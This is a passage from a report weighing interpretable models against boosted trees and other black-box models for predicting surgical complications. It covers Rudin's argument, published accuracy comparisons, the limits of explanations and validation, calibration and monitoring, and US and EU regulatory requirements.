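The first premise fits LIME, which approximates the model, better than SHAP, whose values can divide a prediction exactly. The third is a stronger objection to SHAP because models that behave differently can produce the same chart.

Rudin's example for the fourth premise is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 factors, so if people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain an error. In surgery, software can take the data straight from the patient's record, which avoids typing errors but not mistakes already in the record. An anaesthetist would need only a list of inputs to see that a boosted-tree model ignores frailty.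 With a regression model, the anaesthetist could more easily work out how much to adjust the risk for frailty, but would still have to allow for whatever age and albumin already capture.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because patients could be worse off with a readable model that predicted badly. Rudin's reason for expecting good readable models is that a data set often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a plausible conjecture rather than a proof, and she accepts that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expertise. One method minimises

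$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}$$

With λ = 0.01, a rule is added only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. This threshold would not work for a rare complication. If 0.8% of patients die, a model with no rules that predicts survival for everyone is wrong for only 0.8% of them, so no rule could correct enough cases to be added. For risk scores, Rudin describes a version that evaluates the predicted probabilities and gives each risk factor a whole number of points.

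### Regression, additive models and boosted trees

Most comparisons in surgical patients support the claim about accuracy. Magouliotis and colleagues describe an analysis of 227,087 UK cardiac operations that compared boosted trees with EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for preoperative prediction* compared boosted trees with regression for predicting low body temperature during gynaecological keyhole surgery. Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, tested an additive model, which sits between regression and a full neural network. The table also includes the South Korean kidney-injury models from the start of the report.

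| Outcome | AUROC, regression | AUROC, other model |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.825 | 0.836 (boosted trees) |
| Death after cardiac surgery | about 0.82 | about 0.83 (boosted trees) |
| Death in hospital after surgery | 0.912 | 0.921 (additive network) |
| Low body temperature, test set | 0.865 | 0.821 (boosted trees) |
| Low body temperature, external validation | 0.838 | 0.870 (boosted trees) |

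A difference of 0.01 means about one more correctly ranked pair of patients in every 100. The body temperature results also show that the order can easily reverse between samples.

Other studies had mixed results, but most also found no clear advantage for machine learning. *Development and validation of ‘Patient Optimizer’ (POP) algorithms for predicting surgical risk* found no clear winner between regression and boosted trees, and *Statistical models versus machine learning approach for competing risks in proctological surgery* found no advantage for machine learning in haemorrhoid surgery. An exception is *Machine learning-based prediction models for postoperative pulmonary complications in elderly patients*, in which boosted trees ranked patients by risk more accurately than regression did and were more clinically useful.

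The additive network gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up their outputs. A feature's effect can therefore be a curve, and because the features don't interact, the curves together make up the whole model. Lee and colleagues trained it on 86 features and tested it on 11,997 operations, after which 87 patients died. It had a slightly higher AUROC than regression but a lower average precision (0.176 against 0.207), which measures how many of the patients a model ranks highest have the outcome. With so few deaths, either difference could be due to chance. The study did not include boosted trees, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better on the same patients.

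These results show that regression is often nearly as accurate as boosted trees, which is a weaker claim than Rudin's. She cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, and nobody can take in 86 coefficients together. Shorter models can be less accurate. According to Magouliotis and colleagues, a cardiac surgery score that uses only age, creatinine and the heart's pumping function is simpler but ranks patients somewhat less well. They also expect complex models to have a clearer advantage with waveforms and images, which these comparisons did not cover.

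### When a readable model misleads

Correlated features can make a readable model misleading. In the additive network, both a lower minimum diastolic pressure and a higher average diastolic pressure raised the predicted risk of death. An anaesthetist who looked only at the curve for average pressure might conclude that she should let the pressure fall.

Suppose each 1 mmHg fall in minimum blood pressure adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death, and each 1 mmHg fall in average blood pressure subtracts 0.03. If both fall by 10 mmHg, the log-odds change by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which raises the odds of death by 22%. Someone who looked only at the average's coefficient would wrongly expect the odds to fall by 26%. Both coefficients describe the model exactly, but each gives the effect of changing one pressure while the other stays the same, which rarely happens in a patient.

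A model that can be read directly can still rely on features that only mark sicker patients. In the additive network, having an arterial line contributed most to the predicted risk of one patient who died and second most to that of another.

Some inputs mean little to a clinician even in a short formula. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) replaced each operation's code with the log-odds of the complication for that operation, so an operation with a 2% complication rate becomes about −3.9. A surgeon reading that number would not know which operation it stood for, though a regression could use it.

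A readable model may not help people notice its errors either. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians may place too much confidence in models that emphasise explainability and become worse at spotting major errors, possibly because they have too much information to take in.

### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, doubt that current explanation methods can justify relying on a prediction for an individual patient. They recommend thorough validation instead, and caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

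Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the central argument before replying to it. A clinician often can't tell whether an explanation of one prediction is sensible, so she relies on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, she may assume that the model recognised the kidney, when it could have responded to something else in the same area. The explanation then seems to support the prediction because of her own assumption. The experiment with deliberately biased models supports this concern, since explanations that exposed the fault did little to protect clinicians from it.

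A related argument is that a model doesn't need an explanation if it improves care in a trial. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the kidney example depends on the type of data. Unlike a pixel, body mass index and blood glucose have meaning by themselves, so a clinician can judge whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction. This distinction is fair, but knowing what glucose means doesn't tell a clinician whether the model gave it the right weight. The anaesthetists who saw five familiar features beside a hypotension prediction still couldn't decide whether to trust it.

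The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of a model of death in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. If visiting patterns changed, the model's predictions could become wrong. The two sides largely agree on this use, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor models.

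Average performance doesn't show how accurate a model is for an individual patient, but more detailed testing can address much of this problem. Ren and colleagues looked for groups in which their models made larger errors, and found them among patients transferred from other hospitals, patients with intensive monitoring for minor procedures, and patients with severe abnormalities before surgery. For a surgeon treating a transferred patient, knowing this is probably more useful than a list of the features behind the prediction. Explanations can still help with an error peculiar to one patient, such as a faulty blood pressure reading.

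### What each kind of testing adds

External validation tests a model on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. In one cardiac surgery study that Magouliotis and colleagues describe, the AUROC was 0.83 in the original analysis and 0.81 and 0.79 at two other hospitals. Of the 103 perioperative studies that Arina and colleagues reviewed, only 13% included external validation, and 90% had a high or unclear risk of bias.

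Claims of external validation also need checking. Ren and colleagues developed their models on surgical records from 14 institutions in Florida and tested them on the most recent 20% of operations in the same network. They describe this as robust external validation, but it shows that the models kept working over time, not that they would work in a new hospital. The AUROCs were excellent, at 0.92 to 0.95, but death in hospital was so rare that only about 4% of the patients flagged as high risk for it died, at the alarm threshold the researchers chose.

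Local calibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to the hospital that will use them. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 6%, but only 3% of a hospital's patients have the complication. Roughly halving everyone's odds would correct the average and lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 11%. Even when the average is correct, predicted risks can be too high for women and too low for men, so hospitals need to check important groups separately.

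Calibration can also make an explanation inconsistent with the displayed risk. Ren and colleagues corrected their models' outputs with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the frequency of the outcome among patients with similar scores. SHAP values calculated from the raw score will no longer add up to the calibrated risk on the screen.

Uncertainty estimates show how much evidence lies behind a probability. If 10 of 50 similar patients had a complication, the estimated risk is 20%, but the true risk could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With 1,000 complications among 5,000 patients, the estimate is still 20%, but the range narrows to about 19% to 21%. A clinician might reasonably give her own judgement more weight in the first case. But these ranges are valid only if the patients really are similar. *Trust issues*, a 2020 paper that Cinà co-wrote, reports that uncertainty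 estimates do not reliably detect patients unlike those in the training data.

Monitoring checks whether a model stays accurate after a hospital starts using it. Magouliotis and colleagues note that as surgery becomes safer, a model that nobody updates tends to overestimate risk, which is why the developers of the main American cardiac surgery scores periodically refit them. A single hospital may need years to detect a change in a rare outcome. If it performs 2,000 operations a year and the model predicts 20 deaths, an actual count anywhere from about 12 to 28 could easily be due to chance.

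Prevented complications also make monitoring harder. Ren and colleagues found that their models overestimated the highest risks of death and mechanical ventilation. They suggest careful treatment may have prevented some expected events, but the models may simply have been wrong.

### What US and EU law require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance finalised in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data used to develop it and the validation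 results.

Independent review is therefore a condition for avoiding device regulation, not a requirement for every model. The developer of a black-box model can seek FDA authorisation instead. Software that analyses a signal from a monitor, such as an arterial pressure waveform, can't use the exclusion, however clear its explanations are.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues point out that it sets no specific level of explainability and relies on documentation rather than required explanation tools. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against over-reliance, and override them. It mentions interpretation tools as an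 example but doesn't name a specific one.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

EU data protection law requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions, but Abgrall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The relevant provision covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when an anaesthetist weighs a prediction before making the decision.

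None of these texts requires SHAP, LIME or any other named method. A SHAP chart could help a developer show how a model uses its inputs, but it would not supply the validation results the FDA recommends or the documentation the AI Act requires.

Rudin proposed a stricter law that would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Surgical journals could ask for that comparison without legislation.
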